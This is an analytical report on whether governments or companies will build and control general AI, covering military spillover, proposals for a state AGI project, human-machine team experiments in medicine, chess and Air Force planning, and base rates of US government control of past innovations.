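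A general-purpose technology also strengthens armed forces indirectly, by making the whole economy more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began. By the end of the war its factories, using cheap electricity, were building 30,000 a year. CNAS (2021) describes the same effect on a larger scale. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

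Horowitz also described a scenario less favourable to civilians, in which some of the most important military uses of AI have no commercial counterpart, such as algorithms that coordinate a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which companies do very well, may need hardening against hacking and spoofing before an army can trust it. Purely military technologies such as stealth are harder for rivals to copy, so the first armed force to develop them keeps its lead for longer.

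Radar fits this pattern. Its physics goes back to Heinrich Hertz's experiments of 1888, but the US wartime research office spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on anything else. Civilians supplied the general technology, and military funding produced one of its most important uses in war.

None of this directly contradicts the civilian-first claim, because a battle-management system is narrow AI. The claim would be doubtful if work on such systems led to general AI sooner than commercial work, but neither Horowitz nor Ding and Dafoe argue that. Horowitz says little about general AI, except that being first would matter only if the leader could lock in its advantage before others caught up, which he thought unlikely.

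### The conversion rate

Hickey suggests using a conversion rate to think about how much civilian progress helps an armed force. If an improvement of *x* per cent in civilian models leads to an improvement of *y* per cent in military capability, the rate is *y*/*x*. A rate near 1 means that almost all of companies' progress also strengthens armed forces.

Suppose each new generation of models is 50 per cent better at civilian work. After three generations, the models are about 3.4 times as good at that work. If the conversion rate is 0.2, an armed force that adopts each generation improves by 10 per cent each time and ends up 1.3 times as capable as it was at the start. If the rate is 0.8, it improves by 40 per cent each time and ends up 2.7 times as capable.

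If the armed force instead built its own specialised systems and improved by 15 per cent a generation, it would be about 1.5 times as capable after three generations. Building would be better than adopting at a rate of 0.2 and much worse at 0.8. The two would be equally good at 0.3, which is 15 divided by 50. These numbers are invented, and military capability has no single unit, so the rate is more useful for reasoning than for measurement.

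Unlike spillover, the conversion rate assumes that an armed force has access to the technology. A model that would be extremely useful in war produces no spillover if an armed force can neither buy nor copy it.

In 2024 Hickey judged the conversion rate to be low. Models were so unreliable that small civilian improvements did not make them usable for many military jobs, and armed forces had to test every new use and retrain their people. He expected the rate to rise as these barriers fell, especially in scientific and engineering research, where soldiers and civilians want much the same help. The rate has probably risen since. Lacey reports that Claude made a US targeting system ten times faster, which suggests a high rate for processing information, but we cannot infer the rate for armed forces as a whole from one system.

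A rising conversion rate affects who builds general AI differently from who controls it. Armed forces have less reason to build their own models when commercial ones serve them well. But governments have more reason to want control of the companies, because a model that helps every branch of an armed force is a strategic asset. Foreign governments will also see it as one. Hickey warns that a state could feel threatened by a rival's civilian model, even one intended only for civilian use, if the state could not get similar access.

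### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of government control. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Most of his argument is about superintelligence, which he expected to follow shortly after AGI.

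He reasons that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon, at least at first, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. No democracy lets a private citizen command a nuclear arsenal. He argues that once officials believe superintelligence matters as much as nuclear weapons, they will not leave it to a company's chief executive, just as they would not have developed the atomic bomb "by letting Uber just improvise".

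Security gives the state another reason to act. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect the file from the full force of Chinese espionage. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help. Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies would slow down if their models looked dangerous. A single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by three months.

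Aschenbrenner argues that governments respond late and then all at once, which is his answer to the objection that the government had no such project in 2024. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted trillions of dollars. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist, had to wait months for $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941. If Aschenbrenner is right, the absence of a government project in one year is weak evidence that there will be none the next.

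Some of Aschenbrenner's dates have held up. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming PhD-level experts on advanced science questions in 2025. He expected the core research team to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, a period that had only just begun in December 2026. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) points out that he invests in AI and so has a financial interest in the subject.

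The project Aschenbrenner describes need not be entirely military. He expects something "more suave" than nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. Civilian employees could still build general AI while the state controlled the result and paid for much of the work, so he could be right without making the civilian-first claim false.

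In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this was the most important of its 32 recommendations. The Commission set a high threshold for AGI of at least human ability in every cognitive domain. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) reports that it also wanted AI projects to get a "DX" rating, which puts their orders ahead of others at suppliers. But the Commission stressed partnerships with companies and gave no specific investment strategy, as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reports. The proposal therefore left open who would build AGI.

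By 2025, the Commission's top recommendation had changed to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. A research paper the Commission published in March 2026, *Two Loops*, is much closer to Ding and Dafoe's theory. It warns that China could gain an advantage by spreading open models through its factories and collecting the data they generate, even if export controls deny it the chips for training the largest models.

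The US government might not need a new law to take control of frontier AI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use these powers to reserve the necessary computing power for its own project. No other organisation could then train a frontier model, and the government would not have to nationalise any company. She adds that this is a literal reading of the Act, and that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

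Officials could also begin informally, by asking companies to keep them informed and hinting at legal action if they refused. Outsiders would find this hard to see. Officials would still be making far fewer than half of the important decisions, but the arrangement could make a later takeover much quicker.

### What a state has to own

Nuclear weapons are unusual among military technologies because governments have overseen so much of their supply chain. For most other weapons, an open industry supplies the inputs and the state guards the last few steps. Anyone can buy the steel, computers and electricity that a stealth bomber needs, but a rival cannot copy the bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. No government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, although it was important in both world wars. Britain nationalised its electricity supply in 1948, but by then the technology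 was mature and the reasons were mainly economic.

If a general AI model is an input like electricity, a state can protect its military uses by guarding its own data, software and plans, and companies can keep selling the model to everyone else.

This works only if turning a general model into a military system takes a lot of secret work. Supporters of Aschenbrenner's view think training the model is the hard part. They argue that a few engineers need only months to write the software that turns a model into a useful agent, whereas the chips and data centres for training a leading model cost billions of dollars. A rival that stole the trained model would avoid that expense. On this view a model is more like enriched uranium than electricity, because it is the part a rival would find hardest to make.

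The dispute is largely about the conversion rate. If the rate is low, most of the military value comes from work the armed force does after it receives the model, and the state can keep that work secret. If the rate is near 1, the state has little to protect except the model itself. A general AI should need less adapting than any earlier model, since it could do much of the adapting itself. The electricity comparison was therefore a good reply to Aschenbrenner for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as companies get closer to general AI.

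Even then, a state has options short of owning the industry, such as controlling the largest data centres, vetting the researchers or buying shares in the companies. Government shareholding was under discussion in Washington by August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) set out the background for Congress. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, though a high conversion rate would make them hard to tell apart.

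A state could also take over too late. If several companies in several countries were already close to general AI when it was first convincingly demonstrated, seizing one of them would give the state a lead of a few months at most.

### The runway

A state might also start a crash programme to get general AI sooner. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that money helps only after researchers have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. The paper calls the period after that point the "runway". If the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining problems, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and teams could work on them in parallel.

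From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI. DARPA started before the basic science was ready, and the effort failed.

Levin and Maas also considered the possibility that there is no runway, and that general AI depends on one last theoretical discovery that would make existing machines far more capable overnight. A huge project would then be little use, and whoever made the discovery would win. They thought this unlikely because large engineering efforts had completed the most comparable projects, from the Moon landings to the Human Genome Project.

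In their account, reaching the runway would change governments' behaviour suddenly. As long as officials think that no amount of money would produce AGI soon, they lose little by cooperating with other countries. Once they think that enough money would produce it soon, they feel the pressure Gubrud described to start before their rivals, even if no government wants AGI for conquest.

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the runway had arrived. In late 2026 most of them were present, at least in part:

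- **Progress depends on capital.** This is clearly true, since the leading companies spend enormous sums on chips and data centres.
- **Researchers can estimate what more resources will buy.** They partly can. Models improve fairly predictably in general with more computing power, as Hickey notes, but specific abilities still surprise their makers.
- **Several approaches can proceed in parallel.** Companies can improve chips, algorithms, training data and the software around a model at the same time.
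- **Feedback is fast.** Researchers can test a model's code or mathematics quickly. Long projects and work in the physical world take longer to judge.
- **Key organisations behave as if success is near.** In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and Microsoft's $1 billion for OpenAI was spread over several years. By 2026 some observers were calling the investment in AI the largest that any technology had driven, according to the Congressional Research Service.
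- **There is a clear list of remaining problems.** This is the most doubtful sign. Nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, so nobody can say exactly what is missing.

The runway condition therefore probably holds for AI that matches experts at most intellectual work. It is less certain for AI that matches the best experts at everything, or for superintelligence. If Goertzel is right that current models lack a creative spark, or Bach is right that intelligence should not need the whole internet as training data, building these systems may still require a new idea. Heavy investment does not prove them wrong, because investors can misjudge the runway as badly as DARPA did.

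But companies are already investing on a scale that Levin and Maas expected only from a rich state. They defined a sprint as a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, which they thought was beyond the private sector. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of US GDP a year. The same share today would be about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre project, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. A state could spend several times more, but ten times as much would take about 4 per cent of GDP.

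Money is therefore a weaker reason for a US government project than it was in 2020. A government could still do things that no company can, such as forcing rivals to pool their chips and researchers, or putting counter-intelligence officers in every laboratory. The case for a project now rests more on control and secrecy than on speed. Public money could still make a large difference in a state whose companies are behind and short of capital.

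### What each account predicts

All of these accounts are consistent with companies doing most of the building in 2026, so we can't use that fact to choose between them. They differ over who will control the finished system, how quickly armed forces will change and what governments will do as general AI gets closer.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Dafoe | Companies lead development. Armed forces with a broad civilian AI industry behind them gain most, and the largest military effects take decades. | An armed force without such an industry matches the leaders, or AI transforms most branches of an armed force within a few years. |
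| Horowitz, military-only scenario | Some decisive systems come from military research and rivals struggle to copy them. | Armed forces get equally good results by adapting commercial models. |
| Hickey | As barriers to adoption fall, civilian progress brings larger military gains, and states treat civilian models as strategic assets. | Models keep improving and become easier to adopt, but armed forces gain little from them. |
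| Aschenbrenner | The US government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with companies as partners. | Models become as powerful as he expected, but at the end of 2028 the companies are still separate and make most of the important decisions. |
| The electricity reply | States guard their own military data and software and leave the general models to companies. | A government takes control of the general models themselves. |
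| Levin and Maas | Once the remaining problems are engineering ones, states abruptly start very large projects. | Governments recognise that general AI is within reach, and still let companies finish the work. |

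## Experiments on human-machine teams and machines alone

The argument from integration assumes that people working with machines do better than machines working alone. Researchers can test this before general AI exists, and they have run hundreds of experiments on human-machine teams. Most of these compare the team only with people who have no machine, which is an easy test for the team. A doctor using a good computer program may do better than a doctor without one but worse than the program alone.

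### The average team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 separate results. In nearly all of these, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final choice.

They compared each team with whichever of its members had done better alone. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. The average team had a *g* of −0.23, so on that exam it would have scored about 2 points below its better member and about 6 points above people working alone.

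The last column of the table turns each *g* into a ranking, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A result of 50 per cent would mean a tie.

| Comparison | *g* | Share of the other side's scores that the average team beats |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 74% |
| Team against its better member, all tasks | −0.23 | 41% |
| Team against its better member, deciding | −0.27 | 39% |
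| Team against its better member, creating | 0.19 | 58% |
| Team against its better member, people stronger alone | 0.46 | 68% |
| Team against its better member, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | 29% |

In about 85 per cent of the results, people chose from a fixed set of answers. About 10 per cent came from tasks in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is too large to dismiss as chance.

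Whether the people or the AI were better at the task made an even bigger difference. In one set of experiments, people from the same pool used the same screen and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time when telling bird species apart, and the team 90 per cent. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

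The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because it measures them against whichever of the person or the machine did better alone, which is known only after the test. An armed force has to choose between a person, a machine and a team before it knows which will do best. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform.

### When a person improves on the machine

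Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the machine's strength matters so much. Suppose a machine gets a share *a* of its answers right. A person who checks its work corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. The team then gets *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of the answers right, which is better than the machine alone only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, a person checking its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That threshold rises to 9 times when the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 99 times at 99 per cent. A person who improves a weak machine's accuracy can therefore reduce a stronger machine's accuracy, even if the person's skill stays the same.

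This applies when the person checks the machine's entire answer. People and machines can also do different parts of a job, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance. In those three, the teams did slightly better than the person or the machine alone, but the experiments produced only four results, which are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Newer models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments came before frontier language models and mostly used classifiers, which sort things into categories.

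Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, teams on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the gap to 0.20.

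More capable AI has therefore not made the average team better than its better member. Teams did better when people and AI handled different sub-tasks, as the earlier data hinted, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in the sample were probably well behind the frontier by the time the results came out.

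*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model divides the work between itself and a person. Each had a piece in a small maze. Only one piece could move per turn, the model decided which, and the pair won when either piece reached the target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, could solve every maze alone. It always moved its own piece first when its route was shorter or the two were equal. When the person's route was shorter, it gave the person the first move 82.5 per cent of the time. Command R, a much weaker model, solved only 22 per cent of mazes alone, and whether it called on the person depended little on who was closer.

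The strong model divided the work sensibly, but it used the person because they had a good starting position, not for their judgment. Whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also recommended a direction. The maze needed only five moves, and the four human players had all helped write the paper. Still, people who have hands, access or legal authority that the machine lacks could keep a place in a team this way long after they stop being better at thinking than the machine.

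### Seventy doctors and GPT-4

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

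One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore designed a better way for doctors and a model to work together. They recruited 70 doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, and gave each an hour for up to six written cases.

The researchers randomly assigned 27 of the doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference material, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system showed where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, critiqued each diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it. Two doctors graded all the answers without knowing how each had been produced.

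| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors clearly did better with the AI than without it, and the AI's small lead over the teams could be chance. The AI alone did about as well as it had in the earlier trial, which used the same cases, so the new way of working probably explains most of the doctors' improvement. Supporters of integration can fairly cite this as evidence that organisation matters. But good organisation only raised the teams to about the AI's level, and the AI was a version of GPT-4, which was old by 2026.

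The trial also found a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. When the doctors answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, the figure was 3 per cent. The doctors' answers had evidently influenced the AI's analysis, and an AI that repeats a person's ideas is less likely to catch that person's mistakes.

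Keeping human and machine judgments separate may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and machines made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. The advantage should last as long as people's mistakes differ from those of machines and people's judgments stay accurate enough to be worth including.

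Individual people can sometimes add something too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without it, and they also beat the model alone. But with only three cases, one that happened to suit the students could account for their whole advantage over the model. An earlier trial on managing patients, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), had the more usual result. Doctors with GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than doctors without it, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

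### Chess, from 2005 to 2022

Chess is the only field with a long enough record to show a human-machine team's advantage appear and then fade. In "freestyle" chess, players may use any programs and consult anyone. Two amateurs won the 2005 tournament that impressed the UK Ministry of Defence. It was the first in a series of eight that ended in 2008.

Even then the advantage depended on having time to think. According to a report by Arno Nickel, a chess program called Rybka played in the second tournament without human help and came third out of about 150 entrants. The organisers planned to lengthen the games at the next tournament so that people could contribute more.

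The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge about 850 freestyle performances from the 2000s and a similar number by programs playing alone. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of moves most often, 85 came from freestyle players. But the freestyle players' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the programs'. The human-machine teams of the 2000s were therefore probably better than programs alone, though by less than popular accounts suggest.

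People could still compete at the top in 2014. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the English freestyle player Anson Williams was leading a field of 30 on tie-break after 18 of 29 rounds. In a similar event in 2017, a program called Zor was half a point ahead with most of the games over, according to Steamhammer and Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on a computer chess forum. Zor won, and the best human-machine team came third. In games lasting a few hours, the human advantage therefore seems to have disappeared between 2014 and 2017, although two tournaments are thin evidence for an exact date.

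It lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian champion in a 2017 game with a new move that he had thought of himself and checked by computer. Programs had not found the move because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Such discoveries became very rare after programs based on neural networks arrived, and one of his wins in the world final came from a clerical error.

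Figures from CCLA, a correspondence chess league, show how seldom anyone in these finals could still win.

| World championship final | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 2020–2022 | 88% |

The last figure would have been higher if one competitor had not lost 13 of his 16 games. According to a post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, the next final had 126 draws and no wins. All the finalists could use programs, so a draw does not prove that a program alone would have done as well. But if human judgment still added much, the players with the best judgment should have won more games than they did.

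People in these teams also used to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too. This is a warning for anyone who expects people to keep judging after machines take over the rest of the work.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in ordinary, freestyle and computer-only tournaments. Skill at playing with a machine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. An armed force with excellent officers, or a laboratory with excellent scientists, may therefore still be bad at combining them with machines.

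Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so human-machine teams kept some advantage for nearly two decades after a machine could beat the best person. That interval is not a reliable guide to other fields. It could be shorter where general-purpose models are used, because a better model improves at many jobs at once, whereas chess programs improved at one game. It could also be longer, because chess was unusually easy for machines to master: its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole position.

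### Air Force planners against machines

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for managing a battle, and the Air Force compared the tools with military professionals.

In the second experiment, according to the U.S. Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. In one case only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take an officer 100 hours.

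The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September. Its task was to draw up courses of action, which are plans that assign forces and routes while allowing for fuel, timing and risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives these initial results:

| | Time per task | Viable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Military professionals | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under a minute | 97% for the best tools |

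The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may help explain why fewer than half of the human plans were viable. Even so, the gap in speed is too large to attribute to the choice of tool or scenario.

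Despite the experiments' name, these results do not test the assumption behind the integration argument. They compare people's plans with machines' plans, and do not measure how well a machine's plans work after an officer has revised them. Colonel Jonathan Zall, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, said the second experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". It showed that the software was fast and about as accurate as people, but not how well the two work together.

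Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that one general was more cautious about the results. He said that some of the AI's plans did not work and that a human would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. This makes checking more necessary but also harder, because subtle errors are the ones a hurried officer is most likely to miss. If a tool really produced viable plans 97 per cent of the time, an officer would have to be more than 32 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one for checking to increase the share of viable plans.

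### Short tasks, wars and research projects

Most of the experiments use short tasks with answers that can be scored. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to matter most when data are sparse and judgment is hard. Experimenters rarely study such situations, because a decision is hard to score when reasonable people disagree about the goal. The teams' poor results are therefore compatible with a lasting human role in strategy and command.

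In war, an enemy also tries to mislead the machine. A fake hotel review is a mild deception compared with vehicles disguised by an army that has studied how its opponent's targeting software works. People might notice such a trick sooner than software that has never encountered it, or the trick might fool both. We can't tell which from the Air Force's published figures, because they cover how fast the tools produced plans and how many were viable, not how the plans fared against an opponent who adapted.

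In research, one good idea may be worth more than hundreds of routine improvements, and an average over many small tasks can hide such a contribution. Edwards's new move won him that game, but it was one of more than 50 he played, so it would barely have changed a measure of his average accuracy. Research projects also last months or years, which gives people time to learn how to use a model or to lose skills they no longer practise. Vaccaro and her colleagues say that their averages cannot establish such long-term effects. They also had to exclude from the 2024 analysis any job that a person and a machine can do together but that one of them cannot do alone, which may include some research.

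### If the advantage is temporary

Version C of the argument, which favours a military project, remains almost as strong if people working with a machine no longer improve its performance. This is because it concerns an AI whose owners cooperate with it, and owners can supply computers, money and protection even if they can't do the work well themselves.

In Version A, armed forces concentrate on teaming and leave general AI to civilians. The experiments change this argument more than it first appears. An armed force starts with people, so it matters whether teams do better than people alone, and the results on that comparison are encouraging. If a machine does even better without a person, the force can let the machine do the job. That is still a use of existing AI, so the benefit *I* in the earlier model does not have to come from teamwork. The force may then still prefer using AI to building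 general AI, but because good machines are available rather than because people and machines work best together.

Armed forces that must involve a person in decisions, for legal or moral reasons, may have to accept worse results than the same machine would produce on its own. This gives them a reason to want systems reliable enough to act alone, and some officials will see it as a reason to build more capable AI themselves.

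Version B, which is about how research gets done, depends most on how long human-machine teams keep their advantage over machines alone. Teams may stay ahead in AI research until somebody builds general AI, because a machine that did all AI research better without people would already have much of what general AI requires. But if machines overtook the teams somewhat earlier, skill at combining people and machines would stop deciding the race, and computing power and access to the best models would matter more. Companies were ahead in both in 2026, but a state could buy or seize computing power and models much more quickly than it could recruit good researchers and teach them to work with machines. The end of the teams' advantage would therefore remove one obstacle to a late military project.

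## Past technologies and forecasts of government control

A government that started late would have to take over companies' existing work or surpass it. One way to judge how likely this is would be to count how often governments have ended up in control of important new technologies, which forecasters call a base rate and use as a starting point. The other is to ask experts on the subject or skilled forecasters.

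### Twenty-seven and a half innovations

In September 2024 Luise, a fellow at Pivotal Research, estimated how often the US government had controlled important innovations. The cases came from the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, who had looked for technologies that resemble AGI because they spread through the whole economy, were ambitious goals of a serious scientific field, or had both peaceful and hostile uses. The list has 27.5 entries, dating from 1886 (the automobile) to 2023.

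The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, or 28 per cent, where control means making at least half of the important decisions. The numbers include fractions because several organisations sometimes developed a technology together. The electronic computer, for instance, scores 0.33.

With so few cases, chance could easily have produced a different figure. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval around a share *p* from *n* cases is

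*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 27.5, the square root is about 0.086 and the interval runs from about 11 to 45 per cent. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the innovations were drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, when in fact somebody selected them.

Luise then split the cases by whether they occurred during war and whether the innovation was expensive. "War" covers the two world wars and the Cold War. An innovation counts as expensive if the share of GDP it cost at the time would be more than a billion dollars today.

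| Cases | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Expensive | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Both differences are in the expected direction, since governments spend more freely when they feel threatened and few other organisations can afford a very expensive project. But both are smaller than their margins of error. The gap between war and peace is 15 percentage points, with a margin of about 33, and the gap between expensive and cheap projects is 13 points, with a margin of about 39. The second gap also depends on where one draws the line between expensive and cheap. The internet, at about $675 million, falls just below it. If the internet counts as fully government-controlled, moving it across the line would raise the government-controlled share of expensive projects from 38 to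 44 per cent and lower that of cheap ones from 24 to 20.

Frontier AI is expensive, so Luise suggested giving each expensive case three times the weight of a cheap one. The share then becomes (3 × 3 + 4.7)/(3 × 8 + 19.5), or 31 per cent. Adjusting for international tension makes more difference. Luise used forecasts from the website Metaculus to put a weight of 56 per cent on AGI arriving within ten years and 44 per cent on it arriving later. The base rate was 20 per cent assuming ten years of peace followed by mostly peaceful decades, and 30 per cent assuming ten years of cold war with China. If AGI arrives within two or three years, the later decades no longer count, and the estimate is 35 per cent if the present rivalry with China is a cold war and 19 per cent if it isn't.

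The study found no clear decline in government control over time, though control peaked around 1945. It also found that the US share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52 per cent in 1961 to 39 per cent in 2020. A base rate from mid-twentieth-century America may therefore be slightly too high for today.

The 28 per cent is an estimate for the whole US government, including civilian agencies, so it is too high as an estimate for the US military. It also leaves out every other government. Anderson-Samways included US allies, but Luise counted only the United States, so a technology that the British state controlled adds nothing to the 7.7. The remaining 72 per cent therefore covers other governments, such as those of Britain, Russia and China, as well as companies and universities.

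A government can also control a project that others build. Government employees finished about 6 of the 7.7 innovations, and contractors finished the rest. The study classed everyone on the Manhattan Project as working for the government, even scientists with university posts, but it classed the builders of ENIAC, an early computer, as academics because they worked at a university under a military contract. Counting the Manhattan Project's university scientists as academics too would lower the government's share.

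### Recoding the cases

One critic thought the data looked "sketchy". The aeroplane scores zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the US government during the Second World War. The human genome also scores zero, although the government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. The critic also found the list arbitrary, since it includes both the broad field of nanotechnology and a particular technique for changing which hosts a virus can infect.

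Luise replied that the scores were imperfect but reasonable on average, and that most came from Anderson-Samways, who gave his reasons for each. He treated the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time, as the inventors of the aeroplane. Luise conceded that the list does not use the same stage of development for every technology, but argued that nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AGI.

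The reply works for the aeroplane, because a wartime order for bombers is little evidence of who controlled the first flight. It works less well for the genome. The government directed and mostly paid for that project, so it would seem to count as government-controlled if the test is who made the decisions, unless the share that went to other countries and to Celera, the private company that raced the public project, is large enough to change the result.

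The synthetic poliovirus of 2002, by contrast, may have too high a score. It scores one because it counts as government-controlled, but scientists at Stony Brook University in New York made it with a grant from DARPA, a military agency, and the definition implies that such a grant is not enough for control. Luise also acknowledged that the list omits some obvious candidates, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

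| Change to the data | Controlled | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| Poliovirus scores zero | 6.7 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Genome left out as an international project | 7.7 | 26.5 | 29% |
| CRISPR added as zero, F-35 as one | 8.7 | 29.5 | 29% |
| Computer scores one | 8.4 | 27.5 | 30% |
| Genome scores one | 8.7 | 27.5 | 32% |
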